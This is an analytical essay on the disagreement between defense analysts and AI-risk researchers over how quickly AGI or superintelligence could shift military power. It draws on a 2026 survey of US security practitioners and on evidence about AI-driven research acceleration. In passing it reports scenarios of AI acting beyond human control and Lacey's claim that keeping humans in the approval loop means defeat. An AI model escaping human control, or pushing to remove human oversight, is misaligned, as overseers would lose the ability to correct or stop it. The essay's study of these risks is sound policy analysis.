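# Why defense analysts and AI-risk researchers disagree about how fast AI will transform military power

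## The two expectations and the terms they use

People who study war and people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly agree that AI will change the balance of military power between states, but they disagree about how fast. Many defense analysts hold a gradualist view. They expect change over years or decades, at the pace that armed forces buy systems, train people and work out new ways of fighting while their opponents do the same. Many AI-risk researchers hold an abrupt-shift view. They think the first state to build AI far more capable than any person could gain overwhelming military superiority within months or a few years.

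Governments would prepare very differently for the two futures. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, worked through the choices for the United States. If a breakthrough is close and its effects are permanent, Washington should put nearly everything into reaching it before China, even if that means scrapping its next fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If AI spreads unevenly across sectors, using existing models cheaply and widely matters more, and an all-out sprint could waste hundreds of billions of dollars while China builds up its industry.

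The two views also imply different risks of war. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical nations, one permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker nation loses by attacking and can live with the result of waiting. If AI quickly brings a decisive advantage, the weaker nation has a much stronger reason to cripple the leader's AI program while it still can.

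### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Authors draw these lines in different places. RAND, a research organization with a long history of defense work, and Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned essays on AGI without prescribing a definition. The resulting volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, reports that most contributors had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

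"At or above" human level includes a wide range of abilities. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, count both human-level and superhuman cognition as AGI. Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, uses "superintelligence" loosely in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, to mean AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans do, or in some cases dramatically better. So two people can argue about what "AGI" would do to the military balance while one pictures a tireless staff officer and the other a mind beyond any human's. The difference affects policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports that in RAND exercises on how Washington should respond to the arrival of AGI, participants' sense of how much time they had depended on how they defined it.

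In most versions of the abrupt-shift view, AGI leads to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits the pace. Computing power and energy still limit it, but AI might ease those limits too, for instance by helping to design better chips. Because better systems then do better research, a state that enters this process slightly ahead keeps widening its lead.

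That conclusion assumes that rivals cannot steal the leader's work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and probably the best-known advocate of the abrupt-shift view, doubted in 2024 that American laboratories could prevent such theft. In *Situational Awareness*, he warned that China could steal the key algorithms, or the trained system itself, and start its own cycle of self-improvement.

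Defense analysts more often begin from the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy and the armed forces. Such a technology strengthens a state in many ways, but people have to discover each one and reorganize work around it. This causes an adoption lag, the time between a capability existing and a military using it effectively at scale. Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, gave an example in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025. When IBM brought out the personal computer, the lawyers at his firm thought it would be great for word processing. Danzig sees armed forces thinking the same way when they want AI only to assist the pilot or the analyst.

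### What a decisive advantage would require

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority so large that a state can impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers, and keep that position. It requires far more than winning a war or being the strongest of several powers.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask what would have to be true for superintelligence to produce a "decisive military advantage." They assume the premises of the case for racing to superintelligence in order to show that the case defeats itself, and they do not predict that anyone will gain such an advantage.

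The most basic premise is that military capability will leap extremely rapidly or discontinuously. A leap is necessary because military advantage is relative. If each advance in AI improved weapons and planning only modestly, rivals with their own programs would stay close behind, and the leader would not be dominant. A state could still become dominant gradually if it were the only one advancing and nobody interfered, but Katzke and Futerman consider that unlikely.

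Rivals who see early where a superintelligence project is heading can threaten or attack the data centers and chip factories it depends on. Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which a state could race without a serious risk of such an attack: its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they can win. They doubt that anyone could hide a project of the necessary size. And if rivals have good reason to think they can win, the leader's victory is uncertain.

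Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city. As long as a rival can credibly threaten such retaliation, the leading country cannot dictate terms, even if it is superior in everything else.

All of these conditions must hold together, so the gradualists need only one to fail, but the conditions are not independent. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to produce a large enough leap will also expect that leap to be too fast for others to interfere with and to yield ways around nuclear forces. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on the size and speed of the leap.

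Katzke and Futerman analyzed superintelligence rather than AGI because they think a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and other states could do the same and keep rough military parity. If so, gradualists could be right about AGI, and people who expect an abrupt shift could be right about superintelligence.

### Who holds which view

Aschenbrenner describes several ways the abrupt shift could happen. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. Robot factories could build billions of drones. If AI improves fast enough, the first superintelligent systems might bring about the shift before anyone deploys them widely, because they could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance and a lead of months could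 be decisive. Katzke and Futerman recount a milder case from 2024, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority."

Among the gradualists, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, objects in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that a technical breakthrough is not the same as government adoption. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that even with a "wonder weapon," strong states would still struggle to turn force into political results.

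Profession is a poor guide to which view someone holds, though. Webster counts Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, among the "sprinters" who think AGI is imminent. Mark Beall, who worked at the Pentagon in 2018, warned in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that AGI could bring a decisive and possibly permanent strategic advantage. Some of the firmest gradualists are computer scientists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to bring year-on-year improvement, as earlier innovations did. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out their differences with the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Yet those forecasters also describe progress as continuous, with a sharp acceleration once AI automates AI research, so the abrupt-shift view does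 not depend on a single sudden breakthrough.

AI-risk researchers also disagree about who would end up with the power. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine," whose adherents expect the first state with superintelligence to overpower the rest, from an "extinction doctrine," whose adherents expect similar speed but think humans would lose control of the system. In the second view, no state would gain a military advantage.

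### Two positions between the camps

Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, gave both expectations a place in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on March 25, 2025. Mitre asked the senators to imagine that an AI company announced a model able to do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), lists what might follow from AGI:

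- A decisive "wonder weapon" might suddenly emerge. Mitre's example is a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by the same means.
- The instruments of national power might shift more broadly, for example in the contest between forces that hide and forces that search, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones.
- People without expertise might learn to make dangerous weapons, with AI as a "malicious mentor."
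- AI systems might act with enough autonomy to count as actors in their own right, possibly beyond human control.
- The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, since states could act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve.

The wonder weapon is a modest version of the abrupt-shift scenario. Mitre spoke of upsetting the military balance "in key theaters," and a strike that disables cyber retaliation leaves nuclear missiles intact. In discussing the broader shift in national power, Mitre agreed with the gradualists that the record of military innovation suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Mitre gave no probabilities for either outcome and advised planning for both.

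Danzig also sees urgency, but starts from the opposite position, skepticism about the concepts of AGI and superintelligence. Danzig prefers to call AI "spiky", meaning that it is far ahead in some abilities and behind in others, and told ChinaTalk that its arrival will not resemble the coming of a Messiah who sweeps everything else away. Still, Danzig thinks AI may bring changes as large as Europe's passage from feudalism to markets, which took two centuries, in perhaps less than a decade.

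Danzig argues that the revolution has already begun in cybersecurity. AI automates both repairing and attacking software, so the side that moves first can patch its own systems before an enemy probes them, or plant hidden exploits in the enemy's systems as a deterrent. Danzig calls this first-mover advantage significant but perishable, since it lasts only until the other side catches up and the contest continues with new weapons. Such a lead could matter a great deal in a crisis without becoming a decisive strategic advantage. Danzig sees a practical danger in officials treating a future AGI as a reason to put off work they could do now.

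Danzig's interviewer Teddy Collins, who worked at the AI lab DeepMind and then in the Biden White House, had more often seen the opposite mistake. Officials would tell Collins they understood how important AI was, then predict that it might speed up some well-defined process by 30 percent in eighteen months.

### The questions on which the disagreement turns

According to Pruet and colleagues, by February 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, solve some kinds of advanced mathematics problems and reason about strategy, and AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Models have improved quickly since. Pruet and colleagues also observed that the models' enormous output had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power. They suggested that either the systems were still not capable enough or people had not yet learned how to use them, which is adoption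 lag. An abrupt-shift theorist can accept the first explanation and wait for the next generation of models.

The date of AGI is the most visible point of dispute. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, while others put AGI decades away. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 is not an abrupt-shift theorist if they also think armies will need twenty years to absorb it. The interval between AGI and superintelligence may matter more than the date, because a short one leaves rivals little time to respond.

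Much then depends on whether software alone can be decisive. If AI running in data centers could disable an opponent's forces, the leader would need neither a reformed military nor new factories, and the usual sources of delay would not apply. AI may make cyber conflict more consequential. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main obstacle to achieving strategic results with cyber operations, and that AI will ease that shortage. Even then, attacks might badly hurt a major power without disarming it.

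If software alone is not enough, the speed at which institutions put AI to use limits how fast it can transform military power. An article in The Cipher Brief suggests that the decisive advantage may lie with the state that fields AI-enabled systems fastest, even if another state trains the better model. Danzig, in an interview with Pruet and colleagues, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Nobody can yet observe whether approval and training would delay much more capable AI in the same way, or whether that AI would do much of the work of adoption itself.

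New weapons also have to be produced in quantity. After a superintelligent AI designs a missile interceptor, somebody still has to build and test it, then build thousands more. People who expect an abrupt shift answer that there will be an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth in physical output once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner considers economic growth of tens of percent a year plausible under those conditions, but concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow growth.

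Direct evidence on most of this is thin, so both sides rely on history, and their conclusions depend largely on which precedent they choose. Aschenbrenner cites the atomic bomb and the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead proved decisive, while Horowitz cites electricity and the combustion engine. Katzke and Futerman point out that the argument for racing assumes superintelligence will resemble nuclear weapons, a single development that shifts the balance of power at once. If its benefits instead come through thousands of separate uses, as electricity's did, rivals have time to find those uses too.

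## A 2026 survey of national security practitioners on when AGI will come

In a September 2026 survey, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that works on emerging security threats, asked 111 people, most of them current or former US officials, when they expected AGI. Most gave dates in the early 2030s, close to the dates that many AI-risk researchers give. This is some evidence that the dispute between defense analysts and AI-risk researchers is not mostly about when AGI will arrive.

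A number of experienced national security practitioners in the survey now expect AGI soon, and many of them also expect their own institutions to be slow to use it. This is not enough to conclude that defense analysts and AI-risk researchers now agree on timelines.

### Who answered and what IST asked

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for which IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people completed the questionnaire, 16 of them in an interview. Eighty-seven percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included retired generals and former senior appointees at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House.

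Many of the respondents were not defense analysts in the usual sense. When asked for their areas of expertise, 55 percent chose technology or technology policy, and 35 percent chose defense, command and control, or weapons.

IST defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. This is stricter than the more common test of "nearly all cognitive tasks," but looser in that IST didn't specify how much the system could do on its own. An AI with as much knowledge as any expert could qualify even if it needed instructions at every step, though it would be less useful to an army than one that could run a project by itself.

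For each event, respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. The 50 percent year is the person's best guess, and the other two show how uncertain they are. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent year earlier than the 50 percent year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept those people's best guesses and discarded their other two years, so the best guesses are the more reliable part of the data.

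### The dates

The median best guess for AGI was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected it by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. The median guess for superintelligence was 2038, and the typical respondent expected it about five years after AGI. Eighty-one percent thought the gap would be ten years or less.

Twenty respondents said "never," but only about the step to superintelligence. They may well expect AGI as soon as everyone else does. Most arguments that military power will shift abruptly depend on superintelligence, so they could accept an AI-risk researcher's date for AGI and still reject that conclusion.

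Even the typical answer, an interval of five years, is longer than in the abrupt-shift view. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Five years would give rivals much more time to respond.

Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, and 39 percent were skeptical. If the skeptics are right, a rival might not start worrying about superintelligence until the leader already had AGI, and would lose some of the time that a slow transition seems to offer.

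A vocal minority objected to the survey itself. One respondent wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Others suspected companies of distorting the definitions to attract investment. Respondents who dismissed the terms did not necessarily expect gradual change, as Danzig's example shows.

### What respondents think holds the military back

IST also asked what would most help or hinder the US military's use of AI. Respondents most often cited the workforce. They wanted people who understand what AI can and cannot do, and said the government has too few of them. One predicted that the military that learns fastest will beat the others even if its AI is slightly worse. Horowitz and other gradualists make much the same argument when they distinguish inventing a technology from adopting it.

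Many respondents thought data was the main technical obstacle, ahead of computing power. The armed forces keep their data in separate systems, under different classification rules, and some of those systems cannot exchange information. These barriers can prevent a model from reading the records it needs to find patterns.

Roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles mentioned slow and outdated procurement. Other respondents blamed attitudes more than rules. One described "a culture that confuses caution with control," and another said officials had almost no tolerance for a program that fails. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed ahead of caution, so these respondents were describing habits that persisted after the Pentagon had ordered a change.

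Yet respondents also thought their community underestimates how fast AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report near-universal agreement, but they base this on optional written answers to a question about the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI. That wording invites criticism, and the answers cannot show how many people see no serious gap.

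Some respondents complained of the opposite error. One thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build AI into military equipment. This complaint and the majority's could both be right, because officials could misjudge both next year's models and how long it takes to connect a model to a ship's sensors.

A respondent who held both beliefs would expect AI to advance quickly and the US military to absorb it slowly. Whether this implies a gradual change in the balance of power depends on how quickly other militaries adopt AI. The balance would shift slowly if China's forces meet similar obstacles, but if they meet fewer, American bureaucracy could make the shift more abrupt, in China's favor. IST asked only about obstacles in the US military, so its results cannot distinguish between these two cases.

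### How the dates compare with those of AI researchers

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus question is about a "weakly general" AI system, which is a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains, so some of the agreement may come from comparing dates for different things.

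Another survey allows a closer comparison with AI-risk researchers. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, 59 participants agreed to make their forecasts public. Each gave the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 2032 to 2037. IST's respondents gave a median of 2032, which is, if anything, slightly earlier. The definitions of AGI differed and both groups were small, so the safest conclusion is that the two groups' forecasts overlap.

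Individual forecasts changed considerably in 2026. In January, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, expected autonomous coding, and the path from there to superintelligence, to take longer than the scenario had assumed. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls recording a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened. By the time it came out, many of those experts were shortening them again, partly because AI models had begun to complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

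By November the shorter forecasts had reached the defense press. The trade publication Defense One ran Croxton's (2026) *'I was seriously wrong'*, and its headline cited experts who said superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

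Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, but still saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. IST was right to ask for three dates instead of one, because a median alone doesn't show how likely a much earlier date is.

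AI researchers as a whole are also a different group from AI-risk researchers. In the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Asked when there would be a one-in-four chance of full automation, the middle half of respondents gave years from about 2030 to about 2100. The middle half of the 2026 summit participants gave years from about 2028 to 2032 for a one-in-four chance of AGI. Full automation is a harder test than AGI, and the 2023 answers predate most of the recent progress. Even so, AI researchers seem to disagree with each other more than the typical IST respondent disagrees with the typical AI-risk researcher.

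### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts that superintelligence will soon follow AGI rely heavily on recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop about automating AI research. It notes that leading companies increasingly use AI in their own research, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Several laboratories and outside groups published evidence on the question in autumn 2026.

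Google DeepMind gave two accounts within about six weeks. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

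On November 29, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the process runs without people.

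The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than the self-sustaining loop in abrupt-shift scenarios, though both go by the same name. A laboratory can also release models more often without making faster progress, by dividing a year's improvement among four models instead of two. But Kavukcuoglu credited AI with gains in quality as well as speed, while the October report had found no significant effect. Either something changed in the weeks between the two accounts, or the October measurements missed an effect that already existed.

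AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research very much. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long as before, so research moves less than twice as fast. Most of the project's time then goes to other work, which might include choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

Those who expect an abrupt shift can use the same arithmetic. If AI later makes the other half of the project ten times faster too, the whole project becomes ten times faster, and a long period of modest gains ends in a sudden jump. Gradualists reply that experiments need computing power, and that a cleverer researcher does not make a training run finish ten times sooner.

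*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that bears directly on the part that is left. The research group Epoch AI asked recent AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. This was an early result from a single comparison, but it tested whether AI can come up with a new idea and carry it through, which a research loop without people would require.

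Outsiders find it hard to check what is happening inside the companies. Anthropic had given METR, an evaluation group, unusually close access before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to read it. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

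OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's staff use AI agents, how its researchers spend their time, and what they produce, from lines of code to finished models. The capability of those models matters most for the military question, because writing more code would not threaten a rival unless it led to better models. OpenAI found that agents were accelerating its research but performing unevenly.

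Altogether, this is good evidence that AI helps with AI research but weak evidence that it has started a runaway loop. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The November interview does not refute that description, but it makes recursive self-improvement harder to dismiss as pure speculation, as a gradualist could have done a few years earlier.

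### Whether dates still divide the two groups

IST surveyed a convenience sample, made up of people it could reach, rather than a random sample of the national security community. About 70 people said they expected AGI by 2032. Nobody knows how the people who did not complete the questionnaire would have answered.

Those who answered were unusually involved with the subject. More than 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the sponsors said from the start that they wanted to study AGI, superintelligence and a catastrophic loss of control. An officer who thinks these topics are hype has little reason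 to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questionnaire. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overrepresented people who see AI as an important policy issue.

The answers about risk fit that description. The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A group with such views is an odd choice to represent the gradualist analysts whose opinions are in question, though its members may know the subject and have good reason to worry.

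The survey's written answers give another reason to doubt that its median represents the whole national security community. Respondents wrote that most of the community underestimates the pace of AI. If they are right, their colleagues probably expect AGI later than they do, and a random sample would have produced later dates.

Even if a better survey found that both groups expected AGI at the same time, they could still disagree about how fast it would change military power. IST did not ask how fast the military balance would shift. Its closest question was how AI would reshape conflict. Thirty-two percent of respondents were unsure, 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional conflicts and 15 percent expected no significant change. A respondent could give any of these answers whether they expected the change to take two years or thirty.

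A calculation with made-up views shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. The chance that AGI arrives by 2032 and then causes an abrupt shift is the chance of AGI by 2032 multiplied by the chance of an abrupt shift if AGI arrives by then. The first two people below both put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 63 percent. That number is only an example. It is the share of survey respondents whose best guess was 2032 or earlier, not a probability that anyone gave.

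| | Chance of AGI by 2032 | Chance of an abrupt shift, given AGI | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradualist | 63% | 10% | about 6% |
| Abrupt-shift theorist | 63% | 60% | about 38% |
| Abrupt-shift theorist with later dates | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Gradualist with earlier dates | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The first two people agree on how likely AGI is by 2032, but their probabilities for an abrupt shift, the outcome that would matter most to a defense ministry, differ by a factor of six. Compared with the first person, the third thinks AGI by 2032 is less than half as likely but an abrupt shift is three times as likely.

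Dates still matter, because the reasons behind a forecaster's AGI date can also affect how fast they expect AI to progress afterward. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 because AI is taking over AI research will probably expect superintelligence soon after. Another might reach the same year by extending the steady progress of the past decade, and expect that pace to continue. IST collected the years but did not systematically collect the reasons, so two respondents who both wrote "2032" may have expected very different futures.

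## Would military change stay gradual if AGI arrived before 2030?

Someone who expects AGI before 2030 can still expect the military balance to change slowly. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made this case in a November 2025 essay for Perry World House. Weisiger, who claims no expertise on when AGI will arrive, argues that it would bring real military advantages, but that people who ignore how armies fight will overestimate them, and that being first would matter less than it seems.

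The argument is convincing for AI that is about as capable as a skilled human. It is weaker for superintelligence, because several of its steps rest on the assumption that AI helps existing armed forces make better and faster decisions. People who expect an abrupt shift imagine a system that would invent weapons and run military campaigns itself.

An early date supports both sides of the argument. If AGI arrived in 2029, armed forces would still have most of the ships, aircraft and officers they have today, so they would probably need longer to use it well. But rivals would also have had less time to prepare against it.

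### Why better decisions do not guarantee victory

Weisiger first considers the advantage of superior judgment. It is worth less than one might expect, because an enemy can make itself unpredictable by choosing at random among several courses of action, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. In this invented example, the attack succeeds 80 percent of the time on the unguarded road and 20 percent on the guarded one. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which road to guard, the attack succeeds half the time whichever road the attacker picks, so a very intelligent attacker does no better than a foolish one.

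In the same example, an AI that saw the defending troops move into position would not need to predict the coin toss. An AI could also change the odds by designing better weapons. If attacks succeeded 95 percent of the time on the open road and 90 percent on the guarded one, the attacker would win more than nine times in ten, however the defender chose. Weisiger is right that even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose, but how often it lost would depend on the forces and weapons it had.

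Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come and sent its armor through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had recognized this sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky.

The first military AGI might also have blind spots. The AI systems of 2025 could solve hard problems yet fail at basic reasoning. Weisiger expects a motivated enemy to search for such failures and exploit them. Better models may fail less often, but an enemy might need to find only one serious weakness.

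Physical defenses set another limit. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger argues that intelligence alone, however great, cannot get an attacker past well-prepared defenders. A system that could simulate the whole battle might find the attack with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. AI would help defenders too, and Weisiger expects well-supplied positions that use it to become even harder to attack. In that case, a country with somewhat weaker AI might still hold its territory.

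### Why speed might not be decisive

Weisiger concedes more about speed. An AGI could direct swarms of drones that overwhelm local defenses, or watch a battlefield so closely that nothing on it stays hidden. The conditions that make attacks so difficult today might then disappear.

Weisiger doubts this would last, because whatever gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target, as drones have in Ukraine. Fighting between strong armies also destroys equipment quickly. An army with AGI would need constant replacements, so the output of its factories would limit how much the AGI could achieve at the front.

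The size of the advantage from AGI also depends on the capabilities of the rival that lacks it. Computers can already react faster than people at many narrow tasks, so armed forces could gain much of the benefit of speed before anyone builds AGI. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced militaries and unprepared ones, which was already large when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. AGI would give a smaller advantage against an advanced military that uses AI short of AGI.

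Even after a complete battlefield victory, a nuclear-armed loser could still retaliate, and the winner would still have to turn military success into political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military power. Weisiger doubts that AI-written propaganda would have helped, arguing that no message could make people act against their core interests. People might also resist harder if they suspected that an AGI was behind the occupier's messages. This is plausible, but Weisiger gives no evidence about how persuasive a much more capable AI could be.

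### Horowitz's objections

One of the doubts Horowitz raised in a 2025 conversation with ChinaTalk is that AGI may never arrive at a single, recognizable moment. AI could keep improving while people keep changing the definition, since they tend to call a task "programming" once a computer can do it. Horowitz thinks people could still be arguing about AGI in fifteen years. A discussion summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise treated the risks as growing with AI's reasoning, autonomy and ability to contribute to research, without depending on one milestone.

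This is a good reason to doubt that there is a finish line, but a weak reason to expect slow change. A capability can improve without sudden jumps and still be ten times better after a year.

Horowitz's point about adoption is stronger. American companies might lead the world in AI while the US government lags in adopting it, because of old bureaucracies, the budget process and the relationship between Congress and the executive branch. China might build comparable systems later but put them to use sooner. If so, an analyst could correctly forecast who will reach AGI first and still not know who will benefit first.

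Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from a similar premise, that a state has to convert AGI into power. It offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. Talk of a race makes it easy to overlook that a government could reach AGI first and still come out weaker if it handled the technology badly.

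In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, classes AGI as an information technology, like electricity or the first digital computers. Dumbacher argues that it can have military effects only when someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. She accepts that AGI could cause strategic surprise, but only after armed forces have integrated it into their capabilities.

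Horowitz also told ChinaTalk that if AGI is like having 10,000 Einsteins who never tire, it will lead to many breakthroughs, a concession that complicates the gradualist case. The breakthroughs might include materials that hide aircraft from radar, batteries that make energy weapons practical or sensors that help find submarines. Nobody can know in advance which will come when. Weisiger focuses on how well AGI would fight and says much less about what it might invent. A country that gained several such inventions quickly could change what its forces can do, as in the second version of the two-road example.

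### The reply: AI as a strategic actor

People who expect an abrupt shift can accept most of this and reply that it applies to AI used as a tool. An *enabling technology* helps people and existing organizations do better what they have decided to do. AI that is a *strategic actor* makes the plans, invents the means and directs the operations itself, while people at most choose the goal. It would not need to be conscious, because the distinction depends on how much of the work it does.

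Aschenbrenner's forecast of military dominance in *Situational Awareness* rests on superintelligence. Asked to defeat an army behind prepared defenses, a superintelligence could look for ways to win without attacking them, perhaps by cutting the army's communications, deceiving its commanders or designing a weapon they had never considered. It could run many operations at once and apply what it learned in one to all the others. It could also do much of the planning, testing and logistics that slow down armed forces when they adopt a new technology. Meanwhile it could be improving itself, so that the enemy would face a more capable opponent each month.

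Weisiger's essay considers how well and how fast an AGI would make decisions, but not how quickly it might improve itself. The essay accompanied Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025), which includes the ability to self-improve in its definition of AGI.

Some military writers also reject the idea that AGI would be only a tool. Rong and Hu (2025) did so in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They write that AI is commonly seen as merely "enabling," making existing weapons smarter without causing a military revolution. They think AGI will be "entirely different," above all because it will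 speed up science and technology.

Yet Rong and Hu support the abrupt-shift view only with reservations. They expect uncertainty to remain part of war, doubt that AGI can grasp war's practical side, and insist on human control. The article also doesn't show what Beijing plans to do. Its English translator found no visible follow-up, and later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as procurement.

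In *Humanity's Last Order*, the American military historian James Lacey (2026) predicts that in wars after 2030, AI will completely control at least the decisive early engagements. He also predicts that any country that has people approve or even supervise the AI's actions will lose. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and to disrupt strategy immediately and totally when it does.

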